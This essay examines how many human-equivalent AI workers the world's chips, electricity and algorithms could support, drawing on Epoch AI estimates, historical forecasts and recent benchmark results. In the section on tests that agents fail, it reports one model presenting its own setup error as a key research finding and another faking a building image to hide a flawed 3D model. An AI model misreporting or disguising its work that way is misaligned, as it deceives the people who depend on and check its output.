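Arithmetic speed is a poor measure of how many agents a chip can run, so Epoch AI built an index. It estimates how many agents a chip can serve at once if each has 262,000 tokens in the cache and about 1,000 new ones to process. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that, by this measure, the total capacity of all AI chips ever sold grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while their total 8-bit arithmetic speed grew 2.6-fold.

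*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report, gives a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1 times for the year's growth. Most of the growth came from Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which supply about 73% of the world's capacity for agents but only half of its peak arithmetic. By the index, one GB300 can serve eight times as many agents as an H200, a chip from the generation before. When Epoch tested the index on a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered only about half the predicted output, so the index's absolute numbers are probably too high. Epoch also expects growth to slow. Nvidia's next platform should serve only 2.2 times as many agents per chip as the GB300.

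In October 2026, Jason Li estimated that the memory shipped worldwide through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, the most capable available, or billions on efficient open models. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises his report. An agent is not equivalent to a worker, so these figures need converting. An agent that wrote 35 tokens a second without pausing, the slowest speed users would accept according to Epoch's study of the compute crunch, would write 3 million tokens a day. If a human workday takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, as it did with GPT-5, each agent would do the work of 0.4 to 4 people, and the 33 to 171 million agents would equal 12 to 650 million workers. Newer models may need fewer tokens for the same task, which would raise these figures, but agents also spend time waiting for programs to run, which would lower them.

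Anyone who wants to run a million artificial engineers will have to outbid the existing users of these chips. Epoch AI estimated that at the end of 2025 the world's Blackwell chips could generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second, depending on how much text came with each request. Demand was between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second and was growing about tenfold a year, while supply was growing 3.4-fold. Meta's 85,000 employees alone used 60 trillion tokens in one month, counting both input and output.

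### The falling price of a given ability

The number of workers depends on algorithmic progress as well as on chips. Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI measured the combined effect on five benchmark tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. They found that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a 5- to 10-fold fall a year for frontier models, and an earlier Epoch AI study found a 9- to 900-fold fall a year, depending on the test and the score. The fall was 40-fold a year for GPT-4's score on a set of doctoral-level science questions.

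Chips account for only a small part of the fall in prices. Their performance per dollar grows about 49% a year, so if prices fall 13-fold in a year, other factors must account for almost a ninefold drop. *The Price of Progress* mentions more efficient algorithms and economic forces. Lower profit margins, for example, would cut the price without letting anyone run more workers on the same chips.

In 2025, GPT-5 could already do an hour of a programmer's work, on tasks within its ability, for $1 to $10, while the programmer would cost $50 to $100. A full workday of such tasks cost $8 to $80 with GPT-5. If the price fell 13-fold over the next year, that workday would have cost about $0.60 to $6.

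We can put rough bounds on how this affects OpenAI's number of workers. Its spending on computing has been growing about threefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If it had kept running the same model in the same way, on chips with 49% more performance per dollar, its 7 million workers of October 2025 would have become about 31 million a year later. If instead its costs per worker had fallen 13-fold, in line with prices, it could have run about 270 million. Both figures assume that the workers stay at GPT-5's standard. Much of the progress on benchmarks has come from models that cost more to run, according to *The Price of Progress*, so a company that always uses its best model will see its number of workers grow more slowly.

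### Two forecasts

Dean's April 2025 forecast for *AI 2027* has held up well on hardware. Dean expected the world's AI chips to reach 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, 40 million by the end of 2026 and 100 million by the end of 2027. In January 2026 the total was over 15 million, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. If it grew 2.6-fold a year, it would reach about 39 million at the end of 2026. Dean also expected the leading AI company to spend $40 billion on computing in 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, close to that rate.

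Dean's forecast is for 2027, so nobody can check it yet. Dean expected the leading company to start that year with 300,000 AI copies working on AI research, each producing 230 tokens a second, and to end it with 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second. Both workforces would use about 6% of the company's computing power. Even the smaller one would produce as many words as 8 million people thinking at once.

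According to Staniford's summary, Kurzweil expected that by the mid-2030s the computers made in a single year would have more computing power than all human brains combined. If each brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 8 billion brains perform 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year, which means that roughly 10 million of the 15 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025 were made that year. Together, those 10 million provide 10²² FLOP/s, or 1/800 of the human total. But Epoch AI also estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, a year's production would match humanity in 2032 or 2033. Using Kurzweil's original estimate of 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per brain, it would do so around 2036, close to the date he predicted. Using Dettmers's estimate of 10²¹,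 it would take until 2047.

This forecast looks better than the one about what $1,000 would buy, because total production also grows when buyers spend more. But it is unclear how long they can keep increasing their spending. If chips improve by 49% a year, spending has to rise by nearly 70% a year for the forecast to hold. Starting from the price of a GB300, the chips needed to reach Kurzweil's original figure would cost about $26 trillion in 2036, more than a fifth of the world's current annual output. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, they would cost about $5 trillion, which is more believable.

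The billionfold lead that Staniford's summary gives for the mid-2040s is much harder to believe. Ten more years of 2.5-fold growth would multiply production by only about 10,000. To grow a billionfold in that time, production would have to increase almost eightfold every year.

### Electricity

According to The Decoder, the 15 million H100-equivalents of early 2026 needed a little over 10 gigawatts, or about 0.67 kilowatts each. At that rate, the 480,000 that OpenAI used to run its models in 2025 would have drawn 320 megawatts. Divided among 7 million human-equivalent workers, that is 46 watts each, about what a laptop uses and a little more than twice what a human brain uses. Over 24 hours, it comes to about 1.1 kilowatt-hours for each human workday of output.

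The world generates about 32,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of 3,650 gigawatts. The table shows how much power larger workforces would draw, using Epoch's median and both ends of its 90% interval. The percentages are shares of world generation.

| Workers OpenAI could run | Power per worker | A million workers | A billion workers | A trillion workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 1 W | 1 MW | 1 GW (0.03%) | 1,070 GW (29%) |
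| 7 million | 46 W | 46 MW | 46 GW (1.3%) | 46,000 GW (12.5 times the total) |
| 400,000 | 800 W | 800 MW | 800 GW (22%) | 800,000 GW (220 times the total) |

A million workers would need at most one large power station. At the median estimate, a billion would need more than four times as much power as all the world's AI chips drew in early 2026. A trillion would be feasible only with much more efficient hardware or software, or at the most favourable end of the range, where they would still use more than a quarter of the world's electricity.

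How soon hardware might become that efficient depends on which trend we use. The undated essay *Energy requirements of the singularity* cites Koomey's law, which says that computations per joule double about every 1.57 years. Running a trillion of the 46-watt workers on a tenth of the world's electricity would require a 125-fold improvement in efficiency, which would take 11 years at that pace. AI hardware has been improving more slowly. In Dean's figures, the power needed per H100-equivalent falls from 1.3 kilowatts in 2023 to 0.55 in 2027, so efficiency doubles about every three years. At that rate, the improvement would take about 22 years, unless better software shortens the wait.

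According to the essay, efficiency and the world's computing capacity were growing at about the same rate when it was written, so computing's total energy use was hardly changing. That is no longer true of AI. If capacity grows 2.6-fold a year while efficiency improves by about 25%, the power AI chips need roughly doubles every year.

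## Whether enough computing power brings the right algorithms with it

Moravec and Kurzweil used the price of hardware to predict when human-level machines would arrive. They assumed that computing power was the limiting factor and that the software would follow soon after computing became cheap.

Cheap computing can help researchers find the right algorithms. It lets more of them try more ideas, and it makes crude methods practical that would once have taken centuries to run. But finding the right algorithms may also require things that buying more chips can't provide.

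### Three routes to the software

The most literal route is to copy a brain. One would preserve it, scan it finely enough to see every synapse, trace the wiring, and run a simulation in which each neuron responds as the original did. Tracing and simulating take a lot of computing, but scanning depends on microscopes. The simulation also requires data on how strong each connection is and how each type of cell behaves, which a wiring diagram doesn't show very well. Biologists published a nearly complete diagram of a roundworm's 302 neurons in 1986. Decades later, researchers still couldn't predict the worm's behaviour from it, although simulating 302 neurons takes hardly any computing.

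In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* that we would have to understand a great deal about the brain to build a human-equivalent mind. In a passage that Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes, they compared the task to simulating a bird in flight, which requires knowing how the bird's parts work together as well as having a complete diagram of its anatomy. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that scanning lets us simulate systems we don't understand. Cannon is right that we could copy a brain without knowing how it designs a bridge, but we would still need an accurate account of neurons. If the copy failed to think, we would have little evidence of which missing detail was to blame.

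Another route is to search for algorithms as evolution did. A program generates many candidates, keeps those that do best on some test, varies them and repeats. Nobody has to understand the winner, so this is the purest case of computing standing in for ideas. It is also hopelessly expensive if we do it nature's way. Perhaps 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. Suppose each has 100,000 neurons, and each neuron takes 10⁴ FLOP/s, which is Carlsmith's central figure for the human brain divided by its 10¹¹ neurons. The insects alone then amount to

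10¹⁹ × 10⁵ × 10⁴ = 10²⁸ FLOP/s,

or about 1.3 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP over 400 million years. The 39 million H100-equivalents that the world should have by the end of 2026 would need about 100 trillion years to do as much.

A designer could take enormous shortcuts, since natural selection wasn't directed at producing engineers, but would have to supply a simulated world in which intelligence is an advantage and a test that picks out candidates only slightly cleverer than the rest. In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, doubted that the method could work at all. He called evolution brilliant at optimising but stupid at strategising, since it made marvellous feet, fins and claws but never an animal with wheels. He added that researchers had been evolving software for over a decade and had some impressive isolated results, but had not made software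 better in general.

The route that worked is to train a general learning system on data. A language model starts with random weights. The training program gives it a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next token with the real one, and nudges every weight in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The computing this takes is roughly

FLOP = 6 × number of weights × number of tokens.

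Training takes six operations per weight for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens of text therefore takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which 20,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed could do in about nine days.

The text is harder to obtain than the nine days. At 380 words a minute, sixteen hours a day, a person would need about 56,000 years to read 10 trillion tokens. A civilisation could take this route only if it had already written that much and put it where programs could collect it. It would also need a network design that keeps improving as the network grows, which many designs don't do.

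### Why software might not follow

In his essay on Resilience, Staniford agreed that computers had mastered one skill after another and expected this to continue, but he disputed the date. He wrote that in 2010 computer scientists had no real idea how to produce anything as general and flexible as human reasoning. They would need major conceptual breakthroughs, and nobody can predict the timing of a breakthrough from trends in chip speed.

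Lanier complained that software hardly improves when hardware does, and may even get worse. Around 1990, a program on his laptop took about an hour to index his files so that he could search them. By 2000 his laptop was far faster in every respect, but he had to leave the indexing to run overnight.

Lanier blamed several things. Many programs need more than twice the work for twice the data. A program that compares every file with every other makes 45 comparisons for ten files and 4,950 for a hundred, so a computer ten times as fast would still take 11 times as long to compare the hundred. Parts of a computer also improve at different rates, and the slowest holds up the rest. In Lanier's laptop, the hard disk had improved faster than the connection to it. Large programs accumulate old code that newer code has to work around. Software is also brittle, because one small mistake can stop a whole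 program, whereas a living thing would only do a little worse.

Some of Lanier's colleagues expected to escape these problems by running a neural network on top of the old software, which it would rewrite once it grew large enough. Lanier replied that in every example we know, the parts of a system that change fast can't change very much. Germs quickly become resistant to a new drug, but they would take a very long time to evolve into owls. He granted that speech recognition and translation had improved, but he saw no evidence that faster chips could overcome these problems without further intellectual achievements that nobody could foresee.

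Allen and Greaves made a different argument, about the pace of science. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* reports their view that human-level software would have to come from understanding the brain in detail, duplicating brains, or building an equivalent from scratch. They thought the first was unlikely by 2045, Kurzweil's date, unless science sped up massively, and they thought science was more likely to slow down. Kling's *The Complexity Brake* quotes their explanation that the deeper we go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge we need and the more complicated our theories become. They called this the complexity brake. They considered the brain an especially bad case, because evolution had shaped each of its structures for a particular job, whereas a computer chip repeats the same transistor billions of times. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes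 them as saying that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more".

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine later that month. He disputed the charge that software lags behind by citing a report to the US president about a production-planning problem. The problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute by 2003, an improvement of 43 million times. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. He also argued that the brain's design can't be as complicated as Allen and Greaves supposed, because it has to fit in the genome. He put the genome's design information at about 50 million bytes after compression, half of it for the brain, so the brain's trillions of connections must come from a much smaller set of repeated patterns.

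The planning example shows that algorithms can improve faster than chips, which is a good answer to Lanier. It is a weaker answer to Staniford, because mathematicians in 1988 already had a slow method for solving the problem and only had to speed it up, whereas in 2011 nobody had even a slow method for general reasoning. The genome argument also proves less than Kurzweil wanted, since a short design can still be very hard to work out from the brain it produces. But he had a point that a compact design could produce a very complicated result. The weights of Kimi K2.6 fill 500 gigabytes, while the program that trains such a model is tiny by comparison. Its engineers didn't write what is in the weights and understand only a little of it.

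### What happened

In 2008, IBM's Roadrunner became the first supercomputer to reach 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. By Carlsmith's central estimate, that is enough computing power to match the human brain, but for about fifteen years nobody could make such a machine do even a junior office worker's job. So the software did not follow within a few years of the hardware.

A defender of the premise can answer that finding the right algorithms for a mind takes far more computing than running them. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train by outside estimates. Roadrunner would have needed more than 600 years to do that much computing. The premise fits the evidence much better if we count the hardware needed for training, since capable models appeared soon after companies could afford training runs of that size.

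Even so, training GPT-4 took about twenty times as much computing as a brain does in its first thirty years, using Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain. GPT-4 also had far more to read, yet it was still much worse than an educated thirty-year-old at most long pieces of work. If Carlsmith's figure is about right, our learning algorithms use computing and experience much less efficiently than the brain's do, and companies have partly made up for this by buying more computing and data.

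Companies could put so much computing power to use only because of better algorithms. Before 2017, most language networks read a text one word at a time. Each step depended on the one before, so chips built to do thousands of multiplications at once were mostly idle. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, processes a whole passage at once during training. Researchers then found that a transformer's errors fall smoothly and predictably as its weights, data and training computation grow together, which gave companies a reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a single training run. Later they added reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems whose answers can be checked, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

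The same mixture went into GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model of September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of research and large bets on pretraining (the text-prediction stage), reinforcement learning and alignment. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, described it as the company's first "Stargate" model, a reference to OpenAI's programme of giant data centres. It also called the model's design "lightly looped", meaning that data passes through some of the same layers more than once. The model scored about 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

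These developments support some of the old objections more than others. Staniford was right that progress required new ideas and that nobody could predict when they would come, though the important ones came sooner than he probably expected. Lanier's account still fits ordinary programs, and it fits transformers in one respect, because the work of relating every token to every other grows with the square of the text's length. But he was wrong about neural networks, whose fast-changing part turned out to be able to change a great deal. The brake that Allen and Greaves described may be real for neuroscience, but it did little to slow AI, because the companies never needed to understand the brain.

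### How much comes from algorithms

In *The Price of Progress* (November 2025), Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much cheaper hardware, competition and better methods each contributed to the 5- to 10-fold yearly fall in the price of a given level of AI performance. To remove the effect of competition, they looked only at open models, whose prices stay fairly close to the cost of running them because any company may host them. They then divided the remaining fall by the fall in hardware prices, which left about a threefold improvement a year that they credited to algorithms.

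If this trend and the 1.49-fold yearly gain from hardware both held for five years, the gains would be

hardware: 1.49⁵ ≈ 7

algorithms: 3⁵ ≈ 240

together: about 1,800.

Hardware improvements alone would take seventeen years to produce a thousandfold gain, but adding algorithmic improvements would shorten that to less than five. By the end of that shorter period, an AI worker that initially needed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would need about 4 × 10¹².

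Until someone has a working algorithm, a forecast based on hardware prices gives dates that are too early, as Moravec's did. After that, the forecast underestimates progress, because the amount of computing each human-equivalent mind needs also falls, and faster than the price of computing.

The threefold figure measures only how quickly a level of performance gets cheaper once some model has reached it. It doesn't predict when a model will first do something new. Part of the saving comes from training small models on the output of large ones, which someone must first pay to develop. Algorithmic progress also depends on hardware, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. In 2025, more than half of OpenAI's computing capacity went to training and experiments. Hardware therefore helps produce algorithms, but researchers, data and ideas are needed too.

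### A test that agents pass

Whether our current algorithms are the right ones depends on what they can do, and on some demanding work they already do better than most experts. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in theoretical physics. The specialists took some from their private notes, but more often they altered a calculation from a recent paper so that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. A world expert could typically solve such a problem in a day or less, while physicists in neighbouring fields would need much longer.

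In one problem, which is close to engineering, the agent has to simulate a fluid flowing over a flat plate in three dimensions and measure the size of the main disturbances just above the surface. Another concerns black holes. An author of the original paper took about a day to adapt the calculation from five dimensions to four, and the team thought other qualified experts would have needed several days.

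Five agents worked without hints but could use the web and write their own programs. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34. Without the web, Astra and Opus each solved 46. Many of the problems depend on formulas from the literature, so the models must have memorised a great deal of it. Each agent had only one run, so differences of a few problems are unreliable. The physicists at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, then found mistakes in their own solutions. Astra failed only one problem, which no other agent solved either. The task was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, with some play on the terms in the question.

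Astra's 50 attempts cost $116, or $2.33 each, compared with $400 to $800 for a day of an engineer's time. Astra wrote about 18,000 tokens per problem, less than a tenth of what a person thinks in a working day. But the number of tokens is a poor guide to the result. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, a much cheaper model, processed 27 times as many tokens as Astra and solved 27 problems. Longer work costs more. Astra at its highest setting averaged 1.7 hours and $27 per task on the end-to-end research tasks in *FrontierPhysics* (2026).

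### A test that agents fail

Epoch AI tested whether AI could do the jobs of Epoch's employees. Anson Ho, a senior researcher, started with his own work in February 2026, and the models failed every task. Epoch AI reported that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that looked fine on the surface but had so many errors of fact and style that Ho would rather have rewritten it from scratch. He estimated a 5% chance that a model could do that task by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by around the end of 2028.

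Epoch then built a larger test from work its staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe the first results in *We tried to automate Epoch*. Models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would, and staff graded the output on the points they would check in a colleague's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%.

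A manager would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work, and the models may have collected the easier points, so this doesn't mean that 65% of the job is done. Their mistakes were often ones of judgement. In a pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was studying too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Fable had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to follow but still crammed too much information into a chart. The staff had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable usually got it right first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

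In November the test covered six models, including the newly released Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard on any task. Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did analyse a data centre as well as a contractor would. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

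This is one small employer, and its staff may favour their own way of doing things. But other tests of paid work support the same conclusion. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, computer-aided design and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* counts a project as a success only if the AI's work is at least as good. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the best score rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in eight months. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building whose actual 3D model was still flawed.

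SemiAnalysis' GDPx, from November 2026, comes closer to engineering, since its eleven fields include semiconductors, hardware and materials. Its tasks can last eight hours and take place in a simulated office. In one, an agent must find the facts of a company takeover among about 2,000 files. The best model completed 12% of the work overall, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. Safety filters held back some models in biology and security, so the shortfall is not entirely due to a lack of ability.

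### Why one system gets both results

A system that corrects physicists can still misread its own experiment. The physics problems come with their conventions and numbers supplied. Someone has already decided what to calculate, and the answer is either right or wrong. An Epoch employee starts with a vaguer request and has to work out what the reader needs, which files matter and when a surprising result comes from a mistake in the setup. Chandra and colleagues similarly say that in physics research, a calculation with a checkable answer appears only late, after someone has built a theory and found a good question to ask about it.

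The way companies train models probably widens the gap. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, so models get an immense amount of practice there. A program that recognises a clear chart or a sensible research plan is much harder to write, and using another model as the judge doesn't solve this. AI judges tested for the Remote Labor Index rated GPT-5.5 almost three times too high. To catch the faked building, a judge would have had to open the 3D file in the right software and inspect it, which the agents are bad at.

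Small weaknesses also compound in long tasks. Suppose a task has twenty requirements and a model meets each, independently, 95% of the time. It will meet all twenty only 36% of the time. A test that gives credit for each requirement would score the model at 95%, but a client who needs a usable product would accept only about one job in three. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Claude Fable 5 did best but fully solved only 3% of the tasks. According to The Decoder, the better models' failures on this test are harder to notice. These models meet the obvious requirements but miss details that can be found only by combining several documents.

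Employees also get better at their jobs by doing them. Epoch AI tested whether AI agents improve with practice too, using *Earthborne Rangers*, a complex board game in which players build a deck of cards and can learn from one game to the next. The agents tried few of the 32 basic types of deck, and some used the same type in every game. They struggled even with a written strategy guide. An agent that learns so little from experience may keep making the same mistakes unless someone corrects its instructions or retrains the model.

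Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, calls this uneven profile "Jagged AGI". He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he judges that the newest models almost qualify. From a single request, Fable 5.2 worked out how to control a small keyboard that had no public instructions and wrote six games for it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher about its rival, Astra 6.2, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He found that it could solve extremely hard problems but was bad at working out what the user wanted.

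So whether a copy of such a model counts as a human-equivalent worker depends on the task. For a well-posed calculation, GPT-6 Astra is more useful than most specialists and costs a few dollars. Agents have gone further in mathematics, where they have solved famous open problems, but mathematicians had already stated those problems exactly. Engineering problems seldom start out that well defined. A request to make a heat pump cheaper doesn't specify which part to redesign or what the customer will accept, and when the first idea fails, somebody has to decide whether to persist or try an easier version of the problem. Chandra and colleagues found current agents poor at changing direction like this, though they relied on their own experience rather than measurements. On that evidence, today's software could supply an engineering firm with a great many calculators and programmers, but people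 would still have to choose most of the work and check it.

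## Whether more speed or more attempts makes a mind more able

A firm with a million copies of a model can give each a different task. But sometimes a whole project depends on one hard problem that the model fails to solve on its first attempt. The firm can then run the model faster, let it think for longer, or have many copies try the same problem. All three require only computing power, so if they worked without limit, a firm with enough chips would never need a more able model.

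### A dog's mind at high speed

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, doubted that speed would be enough. He asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, with its mind running very fast, would add up to any human insight. At a million times normal speed, the dog would live those thousand years in under nine hours. Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a human-equivalent mind that merely runs faster and "strong superhumanity" for something more, which he found hard to describe precisely. Bostrom later made much the same distinction between speed and quality.

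Running a mind *s* times faster cuts the time it needs to find an answer from *T* to *T*/*s*. It does not let the mind find answers that it would never have found at its original speed.

Speed would still help a lot in practice, because people die, forget things and run out of funding. A mathematician can't finish a proof that would take 500 years, but at a thousand times the speed it would take six months.

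The dog thought experiment doesn't show which engineering problems are beyond a given model. Unlike a dog, an AI agent can also write down what it has learned and build programs to help itself. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen considered an ant with billions of years to think and galaxies full of notebooks. The ant might come to understand human civilisation, but most of that understanding would be in the notebooks, and it is unclear who would have taught the ant to use them.

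### Problems that grow faster than computers

The novelist Ramez Naam raised a different objection in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, first published in 2014. He argued that even a mind that can solve a kind of problem may gain little from extra computing power, because the computation that many problems require grows much faster than their size.

Naam's example was computational chemistry, which simulates atoms and molecules. The work is still hard, even though a dollar buys trillions of times more computing than it did when researchers started in the 1950s. An exact simulation has to solve the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, and the computation required grows so steeply that nobody attempts it for more than a few electrons, so chemists use approximations. According to Naam, even the fastest and least accurate of these take a number of steps proportional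 to N² for a system of size N.

The table shows how much larger a problem we can solve with a trillion times as much computing.

| Steps for a problem of size N | Largest solvable problem |
|---|---|
| N | a trillion times larger |
| N² | a million times larger |
| N³ | 10,000 times larger |
| 2ᴺ | larger by 40 units |

Naam applied this to AI that designs AI. Suppose a machine is twice as able as the whole team that built it, and designing intelligence is an N² problem. Twice the ability then solves a problem √2 times as large, so the machine's successor is about 40% more able than the machine itself. The successor has only a 40% advantage to work with, so it can improve on itself by the square root of 1.41, or 19%. The next gain is 9%, and so on. Multiplied together, all the gains come to

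2^(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 2,

so the process levels off once ability has doubled. Naam also pointed to Intel, where tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores had spent decades designing better processors. Chips kept improving at an impressive rate, but the rate itself stayed roughly constant.

Gwern disputes nearly every step of this argument. Proofs that a problem is hard usually concern exact answers in the worst case, which engineers seldom need. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is a classic hard problem, yet researchers have solved it exactly for 85,900 cities and, for 1.9 million cities, found a route within 0.05% of the best possible length. People can also change the problem, as warehouse owners do when they put barcodes on the floor so that robots don't need good vision.

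Gwern also objects that Naam's calculation holds the amount of computing fixed. If each doubling of ability takes four times as much computing as the last, progress gets more expensive, but anyone who can buy more chips can keep making it. In an earlier version of the essay, Naam had the machine design a successor only 70% as able as itself. Gwern points out that the machine could do better by copying itself.

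Small advantages can also have large effects. Gwern gives the example of the chess program Komodo, which had a rating of 3358 in 2016. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever, peaked at 2882. Under the rating formula, Komodo would score about 94% of the points in single games against him. If we treat that as its chance of winning each game, it would win a best-of-five match 99.8% of the time.

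A blog post from Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, uses chess to make the opposite case. If exponential improvements in a machine's intelligence bring only linear improvements in its ability to design machines, as in chess, there will be no intelligence explosion. The two examples conflict less than they seem to, because chess ratings are logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying the odds of winning by ten. An opponent would therefore soon stop winning games against a machine whose rating rose steadily.

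Naam's argument is stronger against a runaway than against useful machines. A chemist with a million times more computing who can simulate a system a thousand times larger has gained something useful, but a million brains' worth of computing spent on one problem of this kind will not produce a result a million times better. Naam's list of hard problems also included protein folding. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, trained on structures that biologists had already worked out, predicted the shapes of proteins without simulating the physics in full. Running the old method faster would not have led to this better one.

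### The arithmetic of trying again

Many copies can also try the same problem independently. Suppose each try succeeds with probability *p*. All *k* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Chance per try | 10 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries | 1,000,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 1% | 63% | 99.995% | over 99.999% |
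| 0.000001 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, the first success takes 1/*p* attempts on average. GPT-6 Astra's attempts at physics research problems cost $2.33 each. A human specialist who was right only once in a thousand attempts would be useless, but if the model solved some harder problem at that rate, an answer would cost about $2,330, or three to six days of an engineer's pay.

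The bottom row describes Vinge's dog. For a language model, *p* is almost never exactly zero, because the model gives every possible text some probability, but it can be so close to zero that the difference doesn't matter. A program that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would produce a particular 100-token answer about once in 10⁵⁰⁰ tries.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models up to 10,000 tries at each problem. Coverage, the share of problems for which at least one try is right, often rose by similar amounts with each tenfold increase in tries. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs in open-source software, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9% with one try and 56% with 250. With 250 tries it beat the best system of the time, which fixed 43% with a single try.

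These results also show that a model's chance of solving a problem varies widely from one problem to another. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one try and 7.1% with 10,000, a more than 300-fold gain. But if every problem had had the same 0.02% chance of being solved on each try, 10,000 tries would have solved 86% of them, so the chance must have been far lower for most of the problems. Eight models of the Pythia family solved none in 10,000 tries, and Brown and colleagues suspect that this was because the models' training data contained less code. If so, different training would have helped, but more tries would not.

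### Knowing which attempt succeeded

Ten thousand attempts that include one right answer are of little use to an engineer who can't tell which answer is right. For some tasks, a program can check the answers. A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a mathematical proof, and programmers write tests that their code has to pass. In such cases, coverage and useful results are nearly the same thing.

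Without a reliable check, more attempts may produce more right answers without making them much easier to pick out. Brown and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, answer math word problems. Increasing the number of tries from 100 to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one right answer from 82.9% to 98.44%. The researchers then selected one answer per problem, either by taking the most common one or by having another model score them. The largest improvement in the share of problems answered correctly with any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%. If a model gives the right answer 1% of the time and a particular wrong one 30% of the time, a hundred times as many votes won't make the right one win.

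Checks that are usually right don't fully solve this. Suppose a test accepts all correct answers and rejects 99% of wrong ones, and a model that is right once in a thousand tries makes 10,000 tries. About 10 answers will be correct, and about 100 will be wrong but pass, so only about 9% of the answers that pass are correct. More tries don't change that proportion. If the model were right half the time, about 99% of the answers that passed the same test would be correct.

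*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied this problem in two sets of programming tasks with incomplete tests. Weaker models produced more wrong programs that passed the tests, and no number of tries would have let them match a sufficiently strong model's first attempt. When wrong answers carried a penalty, the best number of tries was often below ten. The models date from 2024, but the limit follows from the arithmetic and applies to any model with an imperfect checker.

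The same is true of much engineering. A simulator that gets turbulence slightly wrong will accept some bad blades, and a search through a million designs is very likely to find blades that look excellent only because of the error.

### Why copies make the same mistakes

If no program can check the answers, we can still average them or take a vote. This works well when the errors are independent, because they partly cancel. But copies of one model have the same weights, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

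Suppose each of *n* copies makes errors of variance σ², and any two copies' errors have correlation ρ. The average of their answers then has an error variance of

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

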